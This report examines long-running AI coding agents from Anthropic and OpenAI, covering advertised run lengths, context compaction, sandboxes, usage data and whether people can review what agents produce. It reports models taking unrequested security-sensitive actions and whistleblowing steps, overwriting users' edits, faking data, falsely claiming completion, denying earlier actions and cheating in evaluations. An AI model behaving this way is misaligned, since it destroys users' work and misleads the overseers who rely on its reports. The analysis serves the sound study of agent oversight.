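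The closest thing to evidence from real work comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff, who used early versions of the model in Claude Code for ordinary engineering. An automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions. Very rarely, the model did something security-sensitive that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as pushing changes to an internal deployment. It did not try to hide the actions that the monitor caught. Anthropic does not say how long the sessions were.

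The chapters on agentic safety and reward hacking contain no advice to customers about supervision. In its summary of the alignment results, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 would still sometimes take extreme steps such as whistleblowing when its instructions invited initiative, though less than Opus 4 did. Anthropic had advised customers in May to be careful with such instructions, but the summary does not repeat that advice.

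## OpenAI's Codex models: from seven hours to more than a day, September to November 2025

OpenAI began advertising long runs two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. On September 15, 2025, it launched GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for programming. OpenAI claimed on the launch page, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), that during testing the model could "work independently for more than 7 hours at a time" on large, complex tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed on November 19. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), this model worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

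Both numbers come from OpenAI's own testing, whereas Anthropic's first claim was based on a customer's run. Further down the same page, OpenAI also told developers to review the agent's work, which Anthropic had not done on its launch pages.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the runs

OpenAI published almost nothing about the runs. In September it wrote that GPT-5-Codex had revised its code, fixed failing tests and ended with a successful implementation, so at least one long run presumably worked. It did not name a task or say how many runs it had tried, how many had failed, how it judged success, or whether anyone had approved commands during the runs. The November claim has the same gaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* noted at the time that OpenAI had shared no details of these workloads.

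The November wording is also looser. OpenAI wrote that Codex-Max could work "independently for hours at a time", but left out "independently" in the next sentence, which gives the 24-hour figure. OpenAI probably meant that those runs were independent too, but the wording doesn't rule out that someone stepped in during the longest ones. In September OpenAI had described success as something it had seen, whereas in November it wrote that the model "will" keep iterating and "ultimately deliver a successful result", which no model does every time. VentureBeat then reported that OpenAI had observed the model completing tasks of more than 24 hours, although OpenAI had written only that the model worked on them.

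The November page includes a video of Codex-Max refactoring Codex's open-source code. OpenAI trimmed and sped up the video and does not say how long the session lasted or whether its engineers used the result.

A run can also last a day because the testers set a time limit that long. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), an agent has 24 hours, and in some experiments up to 100, to compete in data science contests. The agent has to train models, so it may spend much of that time waiting for training to finish. OpenAI does not link this evaluation to the launch claim, but the claim's "internal evaluations" could include it.

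Longer runs were also partly a design choice, because OpenAI built GPT-5-Codex to vary its effort with the difficulty of the request. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5 on turns from its own employees, ranked by how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model generated. On the tenth of turns with the fewest tokens, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. On the tenth with the most, it spent twice as long as GPT-5 reasoning, editing and testing. OpenAI does not report whether the extra time produced better code, so longer runs do not by themselves show that the model solved more of the hard requests.

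METR independently tested Codex-Max shortly before its November release and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. That was only about 18% longer than GPT-5's, although the advertised running time had more than tripled since September. At 80% success, the horizon was about 30 minutes, up from 26 for GPT-5.

METR also tested the model on two projects that it estimates would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a written specification. Codex-Max attempted each project twice, and an earlier version of the model attempted each three times. All ten attempts failed, although one of the stargazing programs got notably further than GPT-5's had.

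Ten failures don't refute OpenAI's claim. If each attempt had a 25% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time, and OpenAI may have picked tasks that suited the model better. But METR's attempts are the closest public test of Codex-Max on projects of roughly that size, and they give customers little reason to expect success by default. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

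### How compaction keeps a run going

A day-long run depends on compaction. According to Bolin, users of an early version of Codex had to type a command to trigger it. A later change to the open-source code, *feat: context compaction*, made it automatic.

After each response from the model, Codex checks whether the number of tokens in the context window has reached a set limit. If it has, Codex pauses the task and prompts the model to summarize the work so far. Codex then builds a much shorter history from the user's earlier messages and the summary. The model resumes from that history alone, and Codex repeats the process when the window fills again. If the history is still too long immediately after a summary, Codex stops with an error message prompting the user to start a new session or shorten the input.

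Keeping the user's own messages is a sensible protection because it preserves the original request word for word. Everything else, including what the agent found in the files, which approaches it tried and abandoned, and why, is kept only if the model's paraphrase includes it.

If an agent compacts its history each time it reaches a limit of T tokens, and the shortened history takes up s tokens, a run that generates and reads N tokens requires about N/(T − s) compactions. For example, if T is 200,000, s is 20,000 and N is 2 million, the agent compacts its history about 11 times. A detail with a 95% chance of surviving each compaction would have a 57% chance of surviving all 11. The real survival rate is unknown and surely varies with the importance of the detail, but small losses can add up over a day.

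OpenAI describes Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across multiple context windows, but does not explain the training in detail. Presumably the model was trained on tasks too long for one window, with compaction along the way, and scored at the end of each task. Such training would reward it for preserving the information it needs later and for resuming work smoothly from a condensed history. Earlier models had to rely on summarizing skills learned in other settings.

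The evidence that compaction improved results is mixed. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations with up to ten context windows and credits compaction with much of the improvement over earlier models. Compaction suits these challenges because they often involve trying many commands that produce long logs. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, repeated its longer tasks with compaction on and found that the model did slightly better overall but worse in some settings.

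METR found no benefit from compaction. Its own harness seemed to do better than a simple one with automatic compaction, and much better than Codex's harness, with which METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at less than an hour. METR could not run the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for different workflows. It also gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Running out of room in the context window, which compaction prevents, apparently wasn't what limited the model on METR's tasks.

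### What a reviewer loses when the history shrinks

Compaction shortens what the model can see but does not delete the record of the session. OpenAI says that Codex gives users terminal logs and cites its tool calls and test results, so a reviewer may still be able to trace what happened in the third hour. Reading a full day of logs is harder, and many reviewers would prefer to ask the agent.

Unless the agent rereads the logs, it can answer only from the condensed history. Suppose an agent moving a payroll program to a new database finds a failing test in hour two, decides the test is faulty and disables it. The next summary lists the payroll tests as passing. By hour twenty, the agent's context contains no record of the disabled test. If the programmer asks in the morning whether anything went wrong with payroll, the agent may say no without intending to deceive.

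In the early version, a reviewer could have read the summary to see what the agent was working from. By January 2026, according to Bolin, Codex was using a newer method in which OpenAI's servers return a shortened history with an encrypted component. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes this component as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". It may preserve more of the model's understanding than a written summary would, and it lets OpenAI keep the model's reasoning private. But a reviewer of a long run can no longer see which facts the agent kept.

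### The sandbox and the approval modes

OpenAI limits Codex with a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's commands can do, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask. At both launches, Codex ran by default in a sandbox with no network access. In the cloud version, the sandbox is a container on OpenAI's servers. On a Mac or Linux computer, the operating system enforces the limits, and the agent can edit files only in the current workspace. OpenAI's own Windows sandbox was still experimental in November.

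With the September launch, OpenAI reduced the approval modes for the command-line version to three:

| Mode | What Codex can do without asking | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions | Edits, commands and network access |
| Auto | Read and edit files and run commands in the workspace | Work outside the workspace and network access |
| Full access | Read files anywhere and run commands with network access | Nothing |

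*Sandbox & approvals*, a copy of an earlier version of the Codex documentation, recommends Auto for folders under version control, where users can undo changes, and read-only for other folders. It urges caution with full access.

In Auto, the agent can edit code and run tests all night without asking for permission. But if it needs to download a software package at midnight, it asks first and may sit idle until morning. OpenAI later wrote that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorization.

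Users can avoid these pauses without giving the agent full access by using a separate setting that turns off all approval prompts but leaves the sandbox in place. Codex then does what it can within the sandbox's limits. If it can't download the package, it has to find another way or report that it is stuck. This is probably the safest way to leave Codex alone for a day, though some jobs will fail because they need network access. OpenAI does not say which settings it used for the seven-hour and 24-hour runs.

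Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that users connect through MCP, a standard for linking models to other software, have to enforce their own limits. If someone gives Codex a tool for sending messages or changing a customer database, the sandbox will not stop the agent from misusing it, which matters more when nobody is watching.

OpenAI's advice about network access became firmer between the two launches. In September, OpenAI told developers they could adjust the security settings to match their risk tolerance, and warned that more access meant more risk. In November, it recommended keeping the restricted mode because web content can contain prompt injections.

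### Destructive actions and other tests in the system card

The most useful safety result for long runs concerns lost work. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during a run. For example, if a programmer corrects a line in a file while the agent is working on it, the agent may find a change it did not make and restore the old version, erasing the correction. Commands that sound harmless, such as one to reset a branch of the code, can erase more work.

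To reduce the problem, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning for Codex-Max. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model received a reward if it left them alone. OpenAI then created a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions:

| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
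| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |

OpenAI does not give the number of test cases or explain the scoring. If the score is the share of cases that the model handled safely, Codex-Max failed a quarter of them and GPT-5-Codex failed about a third. The test is probably difficult on purpose, so failure rates in real use should be lower. But a five-point gain over the previous model is small for a problem that OpenAI directly trained the model to avoid.

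OpenAI's September safety report, *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), included no result on destructive actions. Customers who read about seven-hour runs that month could not have known that the model would score lowest of the three on the later test.

The default sandbox offers only partial protection here, because the files most at risk are in the workspace, where the agent has permission to write. OpenAI's current *Agent approvals & security* documentation recommends committing changes often so that users can roll back in small steps. It also states that the folder holding a project's version history is read-only in the default mode. Users who commit their work before a long run can therefore recover from most mistakes inside the project, but they could still lose uncommitted changes.

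In OpenAI's other coding-specific safety tests, Codex-Max refused every request in a set of malware prompts and ignored every prompt injection in a test built for the Codex environment, where GPT-5-Codex had ignored 98%. OpenAI's examples of these injections are fairly simple, such as an instruction to abandon the task or to output "HACKED!" at the end. The perfect score is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker while browsing the web for a whole day.

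Outside testers found more reason to doubt the agent's own reports. According to the card, Apollo Research found that Codex-Max, like other models, sometimes faked data, pretended to have finished a task or denied its earlier actions. Overall, it covertly deceived about as often as GPT-5, but on specific tasks it more often falsely claimed to have finished. METR manually checked runs it had flagged as suspicious and confirmed that the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs, or about 4%. It counted those runs as failures; counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon by about an hour.

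### "Always" and "increasingly important"

OpenAI's advice on review changed in emphasis between the two launches. In September, OpenAI wrote that it would "always encourage developers to review the agent's work" before making changes or deploying to production. In November, it said this review becomes "increasingly important" as Codex takes on longer tasks. In both announcements, it described Codex's automated code review as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review.

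The November wording is more informative because it ties the need for review to the length of the run. It also drops "always", which could make it seem weaker by suggesting that short jobs need less checking. It implies that a customer who moves from one-hour jobs to day-long ones should plan to review the work for longer, or at least more carefully. OpenAI does not say how much more review is needed, or how to review a day's worth of changes.

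The September page contains mixed messages about this work. OpenAI promotes automated review as a way to "reduce reviewer load" and says that only the most thorough human reviewers put as much effort into every change. It also quotes a technical lead at Cisco Meraki who handed a refactor to Codex while working on other things and praised the "fully tested code that I could quickly hand back". The lead does not mention a review in the quotation, although the team that owned the code may have done one.

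OpenAI seems to follow its own advice at least in part. Programmers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging. OpenAI said in September that Codex was reviewing the vast majority of the company's pull requests and catching hundreds of issues a day, "often before a human review begins". That implies that people still reviewed many pull requests, but OpenAI did not say whether a person reviewed every one or how long reviewers spent.

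OpenAI said in *Codex is now generally available* (October 6, 2025) that nearly all its engineers used Codex and that they merged 70% more pull requests each week. VentureBeat's *The most important OpenAI announcement you probably missed at DevDay 2025* reports the same increase for the 92% of technical staff who used Codex daily. In November the figure was again roughly 70%, for the 95% of engineers who used Codex weekly.

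These numbers do not show that Codex made engineers 70% more productive. OpenAI does not report the size or quality of the pull requests, and a team can increase the count by splitting its work into smaller pieces. Other things at the company may have changed in the same months.

If pull requests stayed the same size and engineers spent the same total time reviewing them, a 70% increase in pull requests would mean about 41% less human review time for each. Automated review could make up for some of this by catching simple errors first. Cisco reported that Codex cut the time for complex reviews by up to half. But Codex also reviews code that it wrote, and a model may miss in review the same kinds of mistakes it makes when programming. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to rate GPT-5-Codex's review comments and found them less likely to be wrong or unimportant than those of earlier models.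 These ratings measured how useful the comments were, but not how many bugs the model missed.

OpenAI assured METR that it did not let Codex-Max perform security-critical functions without some human oversight and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR did not verify these statements.

### Whether the claim and the advice are consistent

OpenAI could argue that the 24 hours refer to the run, while its advice covers what a person does before the result is used. A user who turned off the approval prompts, left the sandbox on and read every change before merging it would have followed all of OpenAI's launch advice without supervising any of the run.

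The defense is correct but limited. The only awkward phrase is "before making changes", since in Auto mode the agent continuously changes the user's files. OpenAI most likely meant changes to the main version of the code, because otherwise its advice would contradict its own recommended settings.

The advertised hours appeal to customers because they suggest that a person can do something else for a day, but reviewing the code uses up part of that time. METR estimates that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. For a project that would take a person 40 hours, that is more than four hours. The customer still saves a lot of time if the code is good, but if the reviewer has to reject it, the customer has lost the review time as well as the day the agent spent writing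 it. The Decoder similarly suggested in its launch coverage that the difficulty of verifying and understanding more code could cancel out the efficiency gains.

A review at the end is also a poor way to catch an early mistake. If the agent misunderstands the database in hour three, it may spend the next 21 hours building on that error, and the reviewer will then have to separate the error from the rest of the work. A five-minute look at the plan in hour four would take far less effort. OpenAI could have recommended such checks on the November page without weakening its claim, since a model that can work for 24 hours does not have to do so without a break.

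The defense is weakest when the agent has full access or powerful connected tools, because it can then do lasting damage before anyone reviews its work. OpenAI's default settings and its advice to keep them address much of this risk, but they also rule out some jobs that a customer might want an agent to work on all day.

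## How long Claude Code runs in ordinary use

The 2025 launch claims rested on a few selected runs. The best evidence on how long Claude Code runs for ordinary customers is Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Half of the turns in the study lasted less than about 45 seconds. Even at the peak in early January, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

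### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used data from its public API and from Claude Code. The API data covers many kinds of work because customers use the API to build their own agents. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it analyzed 998,481 individual tool calls. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so all the running times come from there.

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Approving a command does not end a turn, so the user may have been approving commands during a 45-minute turn. Anthropic also warns that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, partly because agents working in parallel make turns shorter.

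The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before publication, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from the middle of that month. Anthropic suggests that people may have returned from the holidays to narrower work projects, and notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Growth alone could lower the 99.9th percentile. If new users doubled the number of turns but ran no very long ones, it would fall to the old 99.8th percentile.

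The company had Claude classify large samples, including 500,000 interactive sessions, to find out why turns ended and how hard the tasks were. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the conversations, but they checked some classifications against internal data. The running times are the most reliable part of the study because they do not depend on Claude's judgment.

### Thirty hours and 45 minutes

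The thirty hours Anthropic advertised for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 40 times as long as a 45-minute turn and 2,400 times as long as a 45-second one. Even the seven-hour run at Rakuten was more than nine times as long as a turn at the January peak.

These ratios do not refute the launch claims, because the study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions to Claude Code. It leaves out jobs that a script or another program starts, which is a natural way to run an agent overnight. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up, also excludes non-interactive use and calls it "a substantial share of activity".

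Many very long turns could also occur without affecting the 99.9th percentile. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a sample of 95.1 million turns from one week of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding agent. If one turn in a million lasted thirty hours, a sample of that size would contain about 95 such turns.

A single run of more than thirty hours would be enough to make Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4.5 true. But hardly anyone left Claude Code working for a day in an interactive session, so a buyer who expected to do that with Sonnet 4.5 would have been an exception.

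### Newer measurements

Several groups have since published turn lengths. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who chose to publish their logs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) uses records of the daily work of 43 developers. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from the company's customers, who are software teams that buy its analytics.

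| Source | Product and period | Median turn | Longer turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, September 2025 to February 2026 | 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 99.9th percentile: 55 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 99th percentile: 44 minutes |
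| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, one week of June 2026 | 63 seconds | 90th percentile: 6.5 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code, to late April 2026 | 1 minute | 99.9th percentile: 94 minutes |

The definitions differ. Jellyfish Research counts whole minutes and includes idle gaps, so its 94 minutes probably overstates how long the agents were active. Even so, every median is about a minute or less, and all the upper figures are well below seven hours.

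The medians don't show how much of the agents' running time comes from long turns. In the Copilot data, the mean turn lasted 396 seconds, slightly more than the 90th percentile, which is possible only if a few turns are extremely long. The longest tenth of turns would account for about two-thirds of the total running time even if every other turn lasted as long as the published percentiles allow.

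An agent may spend much of a long turn waiting. Zhu and colleagues found that running tools took up about 60% of the time between a request and the final answer. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. Jellyfish Research looked at a few of the longest turns and found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process. Another checked on something every ten minutes without producing any output.

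Jellyfish Research also reports that the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) as ordinary turns, and it describes long-running agents as more productive. But those turns lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced fewer commits per hour.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's researchers instead added up how long each person's Codex agents ran in a day. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on June 11, 2026, and employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes agents running in parallel. Three agents working around the clock would produce roughly 71 hours, and so would a larger number of much shorter turns. Use outside OpenAI was substantially lower. Like Anthropic, the researchers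 excluded non-interactive turns.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, a summary of this research, has the heading "Agents work longer hours on harder tasks". The first figure under it concerns only the difficulty of the tasks. In May 2026, more than 70% of users asked for something that would take a person over an hour. A reader could easily mistake that hour for the agent's running time.

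### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic reports that as users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic sees this pattern as evidence of "some form of active monitoring", concluding that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems.

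That is plausible, but these figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by publication, someone would have needed to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

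The 9% interruption rate also does not show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of a tool that displays an agent's steps, participants looked up particular steps when they wanted to rather than following the whole record continuously, and some cared mainly about the final result. An interruption rate does not measure oversight that happens before the agent starts. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described planning the work with the agent and setting lists of forbidden actions.

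Jellyfish Research counted a turn as having low supervision if a person was active for at most 30% of it. This was true of 83% of turns above the 99.9th percentile in length and 9% of turns below the 90th. Part of this difference arises because the same amount of activity is a smaller share of a longer turn. For example, two minutes of typing is 40% of a five-minute turn but 2% of a 94-minute one.

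Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on its public API for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both are upper estimates, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The company opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene, which they cannot do if they are asleep during an overnight run.

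Anthropic, which trains Claude to ask questions about ambiguous tasks, found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These were the most common reasons for each kind of stop:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
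| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If nobody is there to answer, an agent that lacks a password may have to stop, but an agent unsure which approach the user would prefer can pick one and continue. The user may not find out until the work is finished. Such choices were the most common reason for a check-in, so a long unattended run probably involves several decisions that Claude would otherwise have referred to a person.

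Anthropic also reports that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. They appear to count only questions that Claude asks through a dedicated tool, and the open-source programmers they studied may differ from other customers. It is unclear whether Claude or the user stops the work more often until someone applies one definition to both datasets, and neither dataset shows whether Claude asks at the right moments.

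### Whether users give the models too little autonomy

Anthropic argues that the models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "significant deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly between October and January. If the models' ability determined turn length, the company would expect a jump at each model release.

However, people do not all change their habits on release day, and the seven-day average in Anthropic's chart would make a jump look gradual. Other evidence suggests that releases matter. According to the newsletter Latent Space, the same chart shows a rebound after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. After Claude Opus 4.7 followed, Jellyfish Research saw the 99.9th percentile for that model spike above 150 minutes and then settle near 90, within the range for Opus 4.6. Perhaps people tried longer runs with the new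 model and found that they didn't need them.

Data from Anthropic's staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention was therefore compatible with better results. But the staff may have intervened less because newer models made fewer mistakes. In that case, the figures don't show that even less intervention would have been safe. The success rate also depends on Claude's judgments of which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded.

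Anthropic compares its 99.9th percentile turn length, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. It says the two are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that users do not yet use all that the models can do. However, an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already involve tasks near the model's limit. Users also have good reason to choose smaller tasks when the model has a 50% chance of failing.

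Many turns are short because the request is small. Baumann and colleagues found that 18% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behavior and 13% concerned routine version control. A short turn spent explaining a function doesn't mean the user is withholding autonomy. In the Codex data, Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. A programmer who hands over one large task and then asks for several small corrections will have a short median turn.

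Some evidence also supports caution. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in users' commits. Users interrupted Claude Code or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. An AI model labeled the objections, and it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Code written almost entirely by the agent also cost about three times as much per committed line as shared work.

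These comparisons do not prove that autonomy caused the problems. People who let an agent write everything may have less experience or care less about security, and one rule about build scripts produced a third of the scanner's findings. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. The share of agent code that survived had risen from 44.3% in the April version of the dataset, though the mix of projects and agents also changed. The case for caution may therefore be weakening, but users still deleted about 30% of the code agents wrote instead of committing it, so the work still needs checking.

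How much autonomy makes sense also depends on how well the user knows the task. In its June follow-up, which covers about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Users with expert knowledge of the task delegated more per prompt, setting off about 12 actions compared with 5 for a novice. By a strict standard of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of sessions with at least intermediate users succeeded, compared with 15% for novices. Allowing longer runs would not give novices the knowledge to direct them.

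Johnston and colleagues offer some support for Anthropic's view. They argue that if a model's ability were all that mattered, people with access to it would use it in similar ways, yet OpenAI's employees use Codex far more intensively than outsiders. They point to differences in access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and review processes. OpenAI's employees also have no usage limits, whereas outside customers must consider the price.

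Among outside users, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This estimate comes from a small sample and measures what people requested, not what Codex completed. It suggests that many users are willing to delegate large tasks. For some, the limit on how long an agent runs may now be their ability to check its work, since a company that cannot review a day's worth of changes has good reason to keep runs shorter.

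## Whether people can review what a long run produces

Claude Sonnet 4.5's thirty-hour run produced about 11,000 lines of code. A person would need 27.5 hours to inspect them at 400 lines an hour, almost as long as the run itself, and 55 hours at 200 lines an hour. OpenAI advises customers to review such work before deploying it and presents its AI reviewer as an addition to human reviewers, not a replacement. Whether customers can follow this advice depends on how fast a person can read code and still notice mistakes, and on how much of the checking can be automated.

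Twelve days after the company launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI staff wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of code from autonomous systems "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

### How fast people can inspect code

The 200-line rate comes from *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009). The study covered two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work and record the defects. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects. Someone who spent 55 hours reviewing the 11,000 lines might still miss nearly half of the defects.

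The 400-line rate comes from a ten-month study of 50 developers at Cisco, which ended in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, reading at most 400 lines at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. At 400 lines a session, the chat app would take 28 sessions. Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, analyzed the data and judged reviews by the number of defects found per thousand lines. That number would also fall if large changes had fewer defects per line.

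Cisco's developers apparently did not keep to these limits. The study covered 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, an average of 1,280 lines each, though a few very large changes may account for much of that average.

Both studies predate AI-written code by many years, so their rates are only a rough guide. The programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's data already understood the code because they had written it. Someone reviewing an agent's code first has to work out what it does, which probably makes careful reading slower. But a new chat app contains a lot of layout code and routine tests that a reviewer can skim. How much care the code needs also depends on its purpose. Few people would spend 55 hours reviewing a prototype, but a company might have to for a payroll system.

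### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on review under pressure. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

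Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the levels of use they saw in April 2026. The rest of the doubling reflects trends across the whole company. The size of the effect is uncertain, since two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that were not significant at the usual 5% level. The change in review is easier to see:

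| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

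A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code and found nothing to fix. But people approved more changes this way while the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they probably read each one less carefully. Towards the end of the study, the company also began letting some pull requests through with only AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, as it probably would have if reviewers had started approving a lot of obviously broken code. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These findings are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

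A reversion happens only if someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. Counting reversions therefore misses bugs that programmers repair with a new pull request, security holes that nobody has found, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Reversions per developer rose by 40%, less than pull requests per developer, which rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. AI's share of the company's code climbed fastest after November 2025, so problems that develop slowly had only a few months to appear.

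This company's reviewers were already stretched by changes small enough to read in twenty minutes, even though they were not reviewing the output of day-long runs. A single change of 11,000 lines contains as much code as 180 of the company's median pull requests and would be much harder to understand.

### Review at other teams

The company may have reviewed more than most. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed any human involvement. Some people surely read the code without leaving a record, particularly in personal projects where nobody else has to approve it, so these figures probably understate how often people look.

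*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less alarming figures for open-source projects run by AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted, which suggests that a small number of prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors received less review before coding agents were in use, but their work most resembles a long unattended run.

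The evidence on whether AI-written code is harder to review is mixed. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found in 2026 that 38% of the developers it surveyed thought AI-written code took more effort to review than their colleagues' code. The figure is reported in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an opinion piece by an executive at another software vendor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

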